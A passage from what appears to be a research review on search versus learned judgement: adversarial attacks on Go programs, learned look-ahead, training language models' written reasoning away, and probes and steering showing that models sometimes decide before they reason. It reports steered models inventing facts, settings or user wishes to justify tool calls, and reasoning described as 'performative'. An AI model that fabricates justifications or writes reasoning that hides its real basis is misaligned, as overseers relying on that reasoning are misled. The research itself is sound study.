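This is probably because the search follows each line of play for a limited distance and then relies on the network's estimate of the resulting position. If the network rates the ring as safe, a line that will lose the ring looks good until the capture is close enough for the search to find. Most of these losses are therefore not takeovers, because KataGo did deliberate, but it used the same faulty judgement and reached the same wrong answer. A search can only partly check a cached policy when it gets its estimates from that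 policy.

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions with such rings. A later network won all 50 games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. With 65,536 visits per move for the defender, the adversaries won:

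- 56% of games against a May 2024 KataGo network, which had trained on many more ring positions
- 42% against a network that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence
- 78% against a program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's

The last result makes it unlikely that KataGo's network design caused the weakness. Training did protect defenders against the attacks used in that training, and extra search stopped some of the new ones. One adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Others kept winning with variations on the ring that human players find no harder to counter than the original. The defenders had learned to handle particular rings but had not learned the general rule.

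### Looking ahead without a search program

A program's network may look ahead within its layers even when the program's search is turned off. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, which keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, recorded the network's activations, and inserted them one square at a time while the network processed the original position.

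The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply stood out. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. A probe could also identify the player's move after the opponent's reply from the activations with 92% accuracy. These were difficult puzzles with one best line, so the result does not show that Leela's network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and across several lines of play, though this behavior varied greatly with the position.

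Researchers have found more explicit plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game. They used probes to decode from its activations where it would walk and which way it would push each box. When they edited those activations to represent a longer route, the agent followed it in up to 98.8% of trials for walking routes and up to 80.6% for box routes. The agent's plans also improved when it had extra time before its first move.

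Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and could predict its box pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, which slightly reduced its reward. When the researchers made it wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, which suggests that it had been circling to gain computing time.

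It is less clear whether these networks search. Bush and colleagues saw examples that looked like an agent trying a route, rejecting it and choosing another. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of a network scoring rival plans and picking the best, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism, which extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This counts as deliberation because the network is planning when it chooses a move, even if it never compares complete plans.

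The 2024 Sokoban study also found that the benefit of extra thinking time appeared early in training and remained on hard levels, but slowly declined on medium levels. This pattern resembles the effect of practice on animals. The researchers suspect that the network had become better at detecting when it needed to think.

### When the network drops the right move

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found something close to a takeover within a single pass of Leela's network. They applied the network's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer, which shows what move it would output if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer, but the final output was a different move. Most of these puzzles (87.3%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network output a quiet move instead.

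When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead, they found the same patterns as in puzzles the network solved, with somewhat smaller effects. The network's estimate of who would win also favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. These results suggest that it was not just luck when one of the 15 layers landed on the right move. Later layers put more weight on safety, which is usually sensible in ordinary games. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

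The adjustment is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. In a general set of puzzles, the adjusted network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so the adjustment does more than recover answers the network had already found. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, though the network newly solved 519. A developer couldn't just remove the last layer either, because the network plays far worse without it, and its tournament rating falls from 2,268 to 1,670.

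Search provides the clearest evidence that these moves were mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues took the search used in Leela's training and ran it on the same puzzles, where an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would have taught the network to play the right move, but the positions probably never came up. The full program also finds the correct move with enough search, but it takes longer because the network initially gives that move a low probability.

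### Both routes on the same position

Games are the clearest case for studying takeovers because a researcher can give the network and the search the same position, then increase the search from one visit to millions and see where the choice changes. The rules are fixed and known, so the search never relies on an outdated model of what a move does. The researcher can often check which choice was right, since a checkmate or a captured group doesn't depend on either program's evaluation. This check matters because the network and the search could agree and both be wrong, as KataGo's losses show.

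Language models have fewer of these advantages. A developer can train a model to directly give answers that once required a chain of thought, but the model had no complete set of rules to search with when it produced that chain of thought. Many of the tasks people give these models also have no final score.

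## What happens when a language model's written reasoning is trained away?

Written reasoning makes a language model slower and more expensive to run. Developers can cut the cost with distillation, a term that covers two kinds of training. In the more common kind, a large model writes out its reasoning on many problems and a smaller model learns to reproduce the whole text. The smaller model is cheaper per token, but it still writes its steps before it answers. In the other kind, a model that used to reason in writing learns to give the same answers without the steps. It then computes each answer within its layers, where it may or may not follow the old procedure.

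### Keeping the answers and discarding the reasoning

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a simple recipe for the second kind in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They use "System 2" for any method in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer, and "System 1" for answering directly.

1. Collect questions. Nobody needs to supply the correct answers.
2. Run the slow method on each question several times.
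3. Keep the majority answer, and drop the question if there is no majority. Alternatively, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two options, and drop the question if the answer changes.
4. Delete everything the model wrote before the answer.
5. Fine-tune the same model on the remaining pairs of questions and answers, which means adjusting its weights with further training.

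The filter in step 3 uses agreement as a sign of correctness, so a mistake that the slow method makes consistently will pass the filter and be trained into the weights.

Yu and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta. They used a different slow method for each type of task. For the first two tasks in the table, the model rephrased the question before answering.

| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
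|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of given words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say which way up a coin is after several people may have flipped it | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia questions that include a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Solve grade-school word problems (the GSM8K test) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The model also judged which of two replies was better. The slow method listed criteria, scored the replies on each one separately and combined the scores, which took about 2,100 tokens. After distillation, the model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges 58.4% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the slow method.

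The student can beat its teacher on the letter task because the filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes. Without the filter, accuracy after distillation was 87.5%. The slow method also contributed less to this result than the table suggests. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own filtered direct answers, it reached 69.5%, achieving more than half of the total gain without the slow method. On coin flips, the same control scored only 54.5%, so the improvement there did come from the slow method.

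Distillation did not help on the word problems. About 57% of the answers in the 7,461 training pairs were correct, so a model that had learned the method behind them should have scored far above 7%. A likely reason is that in the last-letter task the model can find each letter separately, whereas in a word problem it needs one result before it can compute the next, and training on the final answer alone provides very little information about those intermediate results.

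### Removing the steps one at a time

Developers can remove a model's written reasoning gradually rather than all at once. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a method for this called stepwise internalization. It starts with a model that has learned to write out every step, then removes the reasoning tokens one after another as training continues.

The paper illustrates this with 12 × 34. Long multiplication splits this into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model handles all numbers with their digits reversed, which makes the steps easier to predict, so 48 appears as 8 4, 360 as 0 6 3 and 408 as 8 0 4.

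| Stage | Reasoning the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the product 48 has gone from the text, but the model still has to add it to 360 to get the right answer. By stage 6, it has to produce 408 from the question alone. If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of reasoning, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens removed so far, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

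−log P_θ(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

Each removal suddenly changes what the model has to predict, which can destabilize training, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks recent adjustments, after every removal. About 2% of the time, they also removed more tokens than the schedule required, to make the change to the next stage less abrupt.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any of the 246 tokens of reasoning that the problem normally took. It was about 11 times as fast as the version that wrote them. When trained directly on answers, the same model got none of these problems right and only 29% of four-digit ones. With eleven-digit numbers, the model trained with this method still had to write some of the steps, but it got over 70%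 right at four times the speed of full written reasoning.

The results on word problems were more mixed. Mistral 7B scored 51% after internalization, 68% when it wrote its steps and 38% when it trained on answers alone. Phi-3, a smaller model, scored 31% after internalization, 74% with written steps and 28% with answers alone, so internalization kept almost none of the benefit of written reasoning. Both models' scores after internalization are far above the 7% that Yu and colleagues got, but gradual removal may not be the only cause, because Deng and colleagues also used newer models and about 378,000 training examples.

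*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) helps explain why the written steps matter even though the finished model never writes them. A middle digit of a long product depends on many pairs of digits, some of them far apart in the question. The paper examined the internals of a model trained with this kind of gradual removal and found that it had learned to combine the right digits, which standard training does not encourage. The written steps had shown the model during training which digits to combine.

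Developers have since found other ways to move reasoning out of the written text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *System-1.5 Reasoning*, first trained a model to reason in internal vectors instead of words and then taught it to skip layers on the easy steps. On GSM8K, it came close to the accuracy of written reasoning with about 92% fewer tokens. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) took a model that answers questions about long documents and added a fraction of the changes from reasoning training to its original weights. At a fraction of 0.5, the model reasoned visibly and wrote 1,637 tokens on average. Lowering that one number to 0.25 removed the visible reasoning and cut the average to 132 tokens, while the model kept its performance.

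### What counts as internalization?

Similar scores don't establish that a fast model does what the slow one did. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a definition that makes the claim exact. Let h_θ be a network with weights θ that produces one output per pass, and let P be a procedure that calls h_θ as often as it likes but cannot change it. For a chain of thought, P generates T tokens and returns the last one as the answer. New weights θ′ internalize this procedure if two conditions hold for every input x:

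h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x)

Time of h_θ′ on x < time of P(h_θ) on x

One pass of the new network gives exactly the answer that the old network reached after many passes. The two networks must differ only in their weights, so distilling a large model into a smaller one doesn't count. AlphaGo Zero's training has the same form, with tree search in place of the chain of thought.

Trained networks rarely match a procedure on every input, so Tsilivis and colleagues add a looser version. It fixes a distribution D of questions x with correct answers y, a loss ℓ that measures how wrong an output is, and a tolerance ε, and replaces the first condition with

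|E[ℓ(h_θ′(x), y)] − E[ℓ(P(h_θ)(x), y)]| ≤ ε

where E is the average over D. This only compares overall error. If the slow and fast versions each get 5% of the questions wrong, they pass with ε = 0, even if they fail on entirely different questions and so disagree on 10% of them. The looser version also says nothing about questions that D doesn't cover.

If internalization were exact, the fast answer would always match what the old model would have concluded by reasoning, so a takeover would be impossible. Most practical training aims only at the looser standard, which allows the fast answer to differ from that conclusion and override it.

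### A case where it provably works

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a network can meet the exact standard. The task is to read a string of d bits and report whether the number of ones at k hidden positions is odd. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 6, the string 01101100 has ones at all three, which is an odd number, so the answer is 1.

This is very hard to learn from strings and answers alone. A guess with all but one position right still predicts no better than a coin toss, so training provides no feedback that the guess is close. Written steps provide this feedback by giving the running result after each hidden position, which in this example is 1 after position 2, 0 after position 5 and 1 after position 6. The proof then follows the model through k phases of training.

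1. In the first phase, the model sees every running result. Each one depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so the model can easily find which bit it is.
2. In the second phase, the first running result disappears, and the model has to produce the second directly from the string. It already uses position 2, so it only has to find position 5.
3. Each later phase removes one more result and requires one more position. After the last phase, the model uses all k hidden positions and no others, and it answers in a single pass.

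For a simplified one-layer transformer, this succeeds with probability as close to 1 as desired, in time that grows polynomially with d. The resulting model gives the correct answer for every possible string.

However, the network's last component was a fixed function that returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, so the network had to learn which bits to count but not how to tell odd from even. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main reason the theorem is more favourable than their experiments.

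*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for transformers with several layers. The model's written steps combine the hidden bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Training removes a whole level of this tree at a time, so 16 hidden bits take 4 stages instead of 15. Each level ends up in its own layer, so the model now carries out in successive layers the steps it used to write out.

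### Counting on unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to simulate simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. A counter modulo 3, for example, starts at 0 and reads a series of numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. It adds each number to its current state and keeps the remainder after dividing by 3. The transformer has to report the state after 15, 20 or 25 steps.

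Networks trained only on the final state failed, while those that wrote out every state succeeded and lost little or no accuracy when the mix of numbers changed. When training gradually removed the written states, many runs, though far from all, ended with a network that answered correctly in one step on ordinary sequences. But these networks were much less likely to succeed on sequences in which large numbers were more common. For counters modulo 3 and 4 over 25 steps, Tsilivis and colleagues found that accuracy on these sequences fell during training as more of the written reasoning was removed.

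The size of the totals could explain this. In the training sequences for the counter modulo 3, 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, so 25 of them add up to about 25, and usually to between 17 and 33. In the shifted sequences, the average total is 40. A network that writes each state never has to handle that total, because at each step it only adds two numbers smaller than 3. A network that adds everything up in one pass and then works out the remainder has to handle totals around 40, which almost never appeared in training. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but have not proved it. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives theoretical support for the part about written reasoning, which can turn an unfamiliar problem into a chain of familiar steps because it uses the same step repeatedly.

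Other results suggest that the networks had replaced the procedure instead of compressing it. Running the old 25 steps inside the network should take many layers, but internalization sometimes worked with just one. For a fixed number of parameters, widening the layers helped more than adding layers. Counters modulo 11 and 13 were harder to internalize than counters modulo 14, 15 and 16. A network can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 side by side and combining the results, but there is no such split for a prime number. Whether the modulus is prime would make no difference to a network that counted one step at a time.

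How developers remove the reasoning also determines whether the model can still fall back on it. Tsilivis and colleagues trained some networks on a mixture of long, short and absent reasoning, with a prompt marker setting the length. These networks could answer at once or write out every state, and they did better on shifted sequences when they wrote. Networks trained by gradual removal did not recover in this way. Only mixed training makes a takeover possible, because the network can give a wrong direct answer when it could have reached the right one by writing out its reasoning. After gradual removal, the network may only be able to give the fast answer. Mixed training also lets a developer compare a network's two answers to the same question.

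### Running out of layers

Without written steps, a model has to fit its work into the layers of a single pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much work can fit as the length of the longest computation a network can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, but the models may learn to do much less than these limits allow.

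Even meaningless tokens can help a model reason. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved reasoning tasks while writing only dots. Removing a chain of thought can therefore remove computation as well as the intermediate results recorded in the text.

In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yijiong Yu (2024) looked for hidden steps in a version of Mistral 7B that had gone through stepwise internalization. Yu gave the model short chains of sums, such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, and trained probes to read each intermediate value from each layer. The values became readable in order, each soon after the one before. The second value emerged around layer 20 of 32 in three-step problems and around layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before it reached the last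 two values, and its accuracy was 4.8%.

Yu compared this with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that had not had this training and was told to answer at once. Qwen often gave the right answer, but the probes found little trace of the intermediate values. Yu suspects the model was guessing from experience. The evidence is incomplete, because the probes read only the last token of the prompt and would have missed any values stored at earlier tokens.

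Both models did much worse when Yu listed the same equations in reverse order, and dividing all the numbers by ten also badly hurt the internalized model's performance.

| Model answering without written steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalized Mistral 7B, three steps | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-72B, three steps | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-72B, five steps | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

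The two models differ too much in size for a fair comparison, but each model's results can be compared across versions. Qwen models that wrote out their reasoning, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored nearly 100% on all of these versions. The internalized model computed real intermediate steps but still failed when the layout changed. When the equations were reversed, the probes could no longer detect any of its intermediate values.

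Models that reason in internal vectors show a similar limit. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found the expected intermediate results in one such model on tasks with two or three steps, but no visible chain of them on tasks with four or more.

A model needs enough layers, but training also has to discover a procedure that fits into them. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a puzzle in which several equally long paths lead out from a centre. The model sees all the connections and the end point of one path, and has to name the first stop on the way there. It must trace the whole path to do better than guessing, so the path's length sets the number of hidden steps. Each model trained on one path length at a time, with feedback only on whether its final answer was right.

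Under these conditions, a small transformer discovered how to trace three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed up to five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could test only with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off, reached seven. A model trained on five-step paths could follow paths of up to eight steps, even though training directly on the longer paths had failed. When models could write the path down, they learned to solve twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

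Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 hidden steps after training on easy and hard cases together. The layers had enough capacity for the procedure, but training on final answers alone gave too little guidance for finding it. Stepwise internalization provides that guidance, so the low limits in these experiments may not apply to a model whose developer has deliberately trained its written steps away.

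### Right answers from the wrong procedure

When training rewards only the answer, a network can learn any method that gets enough answers right. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), Lin, Xie and colleagues traced one such method in a 12-layer network they trained directly on answers to chains of additions and subtractions.

When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the network learned a sound procedure. It never trained on problems of more than five steps, but it solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99% of those with six and nearly 90% of those with seven. Lin and colleagues replaced parts of its activations with activations from altered problems, and found that it computed a result at the end of each equation and passed it to the next.

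Shuffling the equations during training lowered accuracy on five-step problems to about 40%. With the equations in their natural order, the network got 92% of five-step problems right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did, and 4% when two did. This pattern is consistent with a shortcut in which the network runs the numbers together without working out the intermediate variables. Given a = 6 + 2 and b = a − 3, the shortcut computes 6 + 2 − 3 and gets the correct value of b, 5. But if the second equation is b = 10 − a, it computes 10 − 6 + 2 and gets 6, when the correct value is 2. About a third of randomly generated five-step problems contain no such subtraction, so the shortcut alone accounts for most of the network's overall score.

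Language models current in 2024 failed in the same way when told to answer without reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions. The number of steps therefore does little to predict how hard a problem is for a model that uses this shortcut. Lin and colleagues did not train away written reasoning in these models, but their results show that a model can rely on a shortcut when it answers directly.

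A model that relies on a shortcut may learn to reason with more training. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that transformers can learn to reason robustly within their layers, but only if training continues far beyond the point where they fit the training examples. A developer who stops training once the scores look good may therefore stop before the model learns to reason this way.

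### Shorter reasoning with the doubts removed

Some training, such as self-distillation, shortens the written reasoning without removing it. In this method, one copy of a model acts as the teacher and sees the correct solution to a problem. Another copy sees only the problem and learns to match the teacher. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that this can make a model much worse at mathematics.

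Kim and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned to reason from a larger model's full written traces. On difficult problems it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including some 180 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When given the solution, it wrote under 1,900 tokens, with about nine such words. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either with or without the solution provided, and tested it on competition problems.

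| Test | Before | After training on unaided answers | After training on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so the damage came from how the answers were written. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learned to write as confidently as someone who already knows the solution, and stopped writing the expressions of doubt that had led it to reconsider. The short answers also contained much less working, so this comparison can't separate the effect of losing those expressions from the effect of losing other steps.

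A second method trained the model on its own attempts, with the informed copy scoring every token, and reduced its AIME 2024 score by about 40%. In chemistry, the same method shortened the reasoning and quickly improved the score. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of problems. A model trained and tested on the same narrow range can perform well with much less hesitation, but on unfamiliar problems it has to detect when its first approach isn't working.

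## Has a reasoning model already decided before it writes its reasoning?

A model that still writes out its reasoning may not be using it. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. If the answer is fixed by the time the first word of reasoning appears, the rest of the reasoning doesn't affect it. Researchers look for early decisions by reading a model's activations with probes, or by cutting its reasoning short to see what it would answer.

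### Reading a choice before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a choice that agents make all the time: whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In some cases, none of the available tools could do what the user asked. The researchers recorded each model's activations just before the first token of reasoning and trained a probe to predict whether the model would end up calling a tool:

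predicted probability of a tool call = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case that ended in a tool call than to a random case that did not. With ten cases of each kind there are 100 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means the probe puts 95 of them in the right order. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does always predicting the more common outcome.

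The best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks before either model had written anything. Their scores fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end in over 80% of cases.

The researchers then tested whether this signal affects the choice, using a technique called steering. They subtracted the average activations in cases without a tool call (μ₋) from the average in cases with one (μ₊), then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations h as it ran:

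v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates in thinking mode at the strongest setting, each based on 100 examples.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
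|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with similar strength along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general disruption did not cause the earlier flips.

The reasoning often changed to support the new choice. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. When steered toward a tool call, it still notes that the request is about music, but then argues that the user may want the volume tool after all and sets the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning in cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. They gave the same verdict on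 58 cases, and in 53 of those the verdict was that the steered model had invented facts, default settings or user wishes to justify the call.

These results don't show that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began. The steering direction came from activations recorded before the reasoning, but the researchers applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. Steering could therefore have changed the choice by distorting the reasoning. On When2Call, steering flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions toward a tool call in thinking mode, but only 29% in direct mode. If the prompt alone had settled the choice, one might expect similar rates in both modes.

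Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that how well a model's answer can be predicted before it reasons depends on the task. They probed five older models just before the models began reasoning about yes-or-no questions. The probes predicted answers about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour almost perfectly, but on logical deduction their AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on deduction, raising the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%. It makes sense that an answer would be hard to read from the activations if the model hasn't worked it out yet.

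Cox and colleagues also flipped models' answers by steering them throughout the reasoning. In some steered models, the reasoning supported the new answer with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Steering in random directions of the same size also flipped many answers, especially in the smaller models, but always fewer than steering in the probe's direction. Neither kind of steering flipped many answers in a reasoning model they tested separately.

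### What an early probe may be reading

A probe can predict a choice that the model has not yet made. By the time the reasoning starts, the model has processed the whole prompt, and its activations reflect what the prompt contains. In the tool experiments, the activations might encode whether any available tool suits the request. That alone would give a probe most of the information required to predict the choice, even if the model decided later. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no test that distinguishes an early decision from this kind of information about the prompt.

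*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) addresses this problem with a text-only baseline, a second classifier trained to predict the model's choice from the words of the prompt alone, with more weight on distinctive words. If the probe does no better than this classifier, it provides no evidence of a decision beyond what can be predicted from the prompt.

The experiment tested Qwen3-8B, which can run in thinking or direct mode. The model had to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent, for example when the group had accepted a wrong deadline.

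| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

The first two scores are within each other's margin of error, so the early probe gave little sign of a decision. Mendi and Bent then probed a version of the model that they had trained to give its decision immediately. The probe scored 0.997 before the decision appeared, compared with 0.621 for the words alone, so their method can detect an early decision when there is one.

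The score at the end of the reasoning is harder to interpret, because by then the probe may be detecting a conclusion the model has just written. The low scores up to the 75% mark are better evidence that the decision came late, although they come from only 196 cases. Mendi and Bent also found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline when they used complete conversations instead of short extracts.

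Comparing a probe with a text-only baseline can't by itself show whether the model has already decided. A classifier that weighs words captures little of a question's meaning, so a probe on the model's activations may beat it because the activations represent that meaning, not because they encode a chosen answer. A probe can also miss a decision. In another experiment, probes that used a single token performed near chance, while probes that combined information from many tokens could predict the answer.

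The behaviour of Qwen3-8B also suggests that reasoning affected the outcome. In direct mode, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. In thinking mode, it did so at 23.2% of them, so reasoning usually changed the fast response. However, reasoning also made the model miss more of the moments when it should have spoken, 57.9% compared with 2.6% in direct mode.

### Cutting the reasoning short

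Forced answering avoids part of the problem with probes because it collects the model's actual answers. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*.

1. Let the model write its full reasoning and split the text into sentences.
2. Go back to the start, end the reasoning before its first sentence and make the model answer.
3. Repeat this after the first sentence, after the second, and so on to the end.
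4. Compare the answers and find the last point at which they change.

The resulting list of answers is called an answer trajectory. If a model's forced answers run C, C, B, C, D, D, D, its last change comes at the fifth answer. The brief switch to B may be noise, so Datta and colleagues also calculated results counting only changes that lasted several sentences.

Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, averaged over all the tasks. After the last change, it wrote about 760 more tokens on average. But the results differed greatly between tasks.

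| Task for Qwen3-4B | No lasting change of answer | Accuracy lost by answering with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool from a list | 98.8% | Not reported |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 67.0% | 15 percentage points |
| Write a search query | 63.0% | Not measured |
| Solve a problem with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 60 percentage points |

Reasoning mattered more for numeric problems than the average suggests. On these, the model usually changed its answer after reasoning, and it did very badly without it. Tool choices hardly changed, which agrees with the early predictability that Esakkiraja and colleagues found. But the model only had to name one tool from a list, and the right one may often have been obvious. An answer that never changes could be a sound immediate judgement or a mistake that reasoning didn't correct.

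A forced answer may also be a guess that the model would not otherwise have acted on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that models doing arithmetic could often give the correct answer straight after the prompt, but then gave wrong answers when forced to answer during their reasoning. It therefore counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and every later one is too. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of runs in any condition had met this criterion.

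Researchers can also let the model continue from the cut instead of forcing an answer. They generate many continuations from the same point and count how many end in the original answer. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used this method on puzzles and found that commitment, measured this way, grew over much of the reasoning. It jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, when the model first tried a possible solution.

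### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and forced answering with what a reader could learn from the text, using two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A third model, the monitor, read the reasoning up to a given point and identified which answer it had reached, if any. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

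The easier questions came from MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall. On these, probes and forced answering could predict the final answer almost from the start, while the monitor could do so only later. On the harder questions, from the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

To measure the difference, they calculated how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning and took the gap between the two rates. A probe that is right from the start has little room to improve, so a large gap means that the probe could detect the model's choice before the monitor could find it in the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been performative.

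When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed above 90% throughout. On another question, reasoning changed a confident early answer. The model was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, and the probe first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2, with confidence rising to about 90%. After the model wrote that the two versions differ, the probe switched to the new answer.

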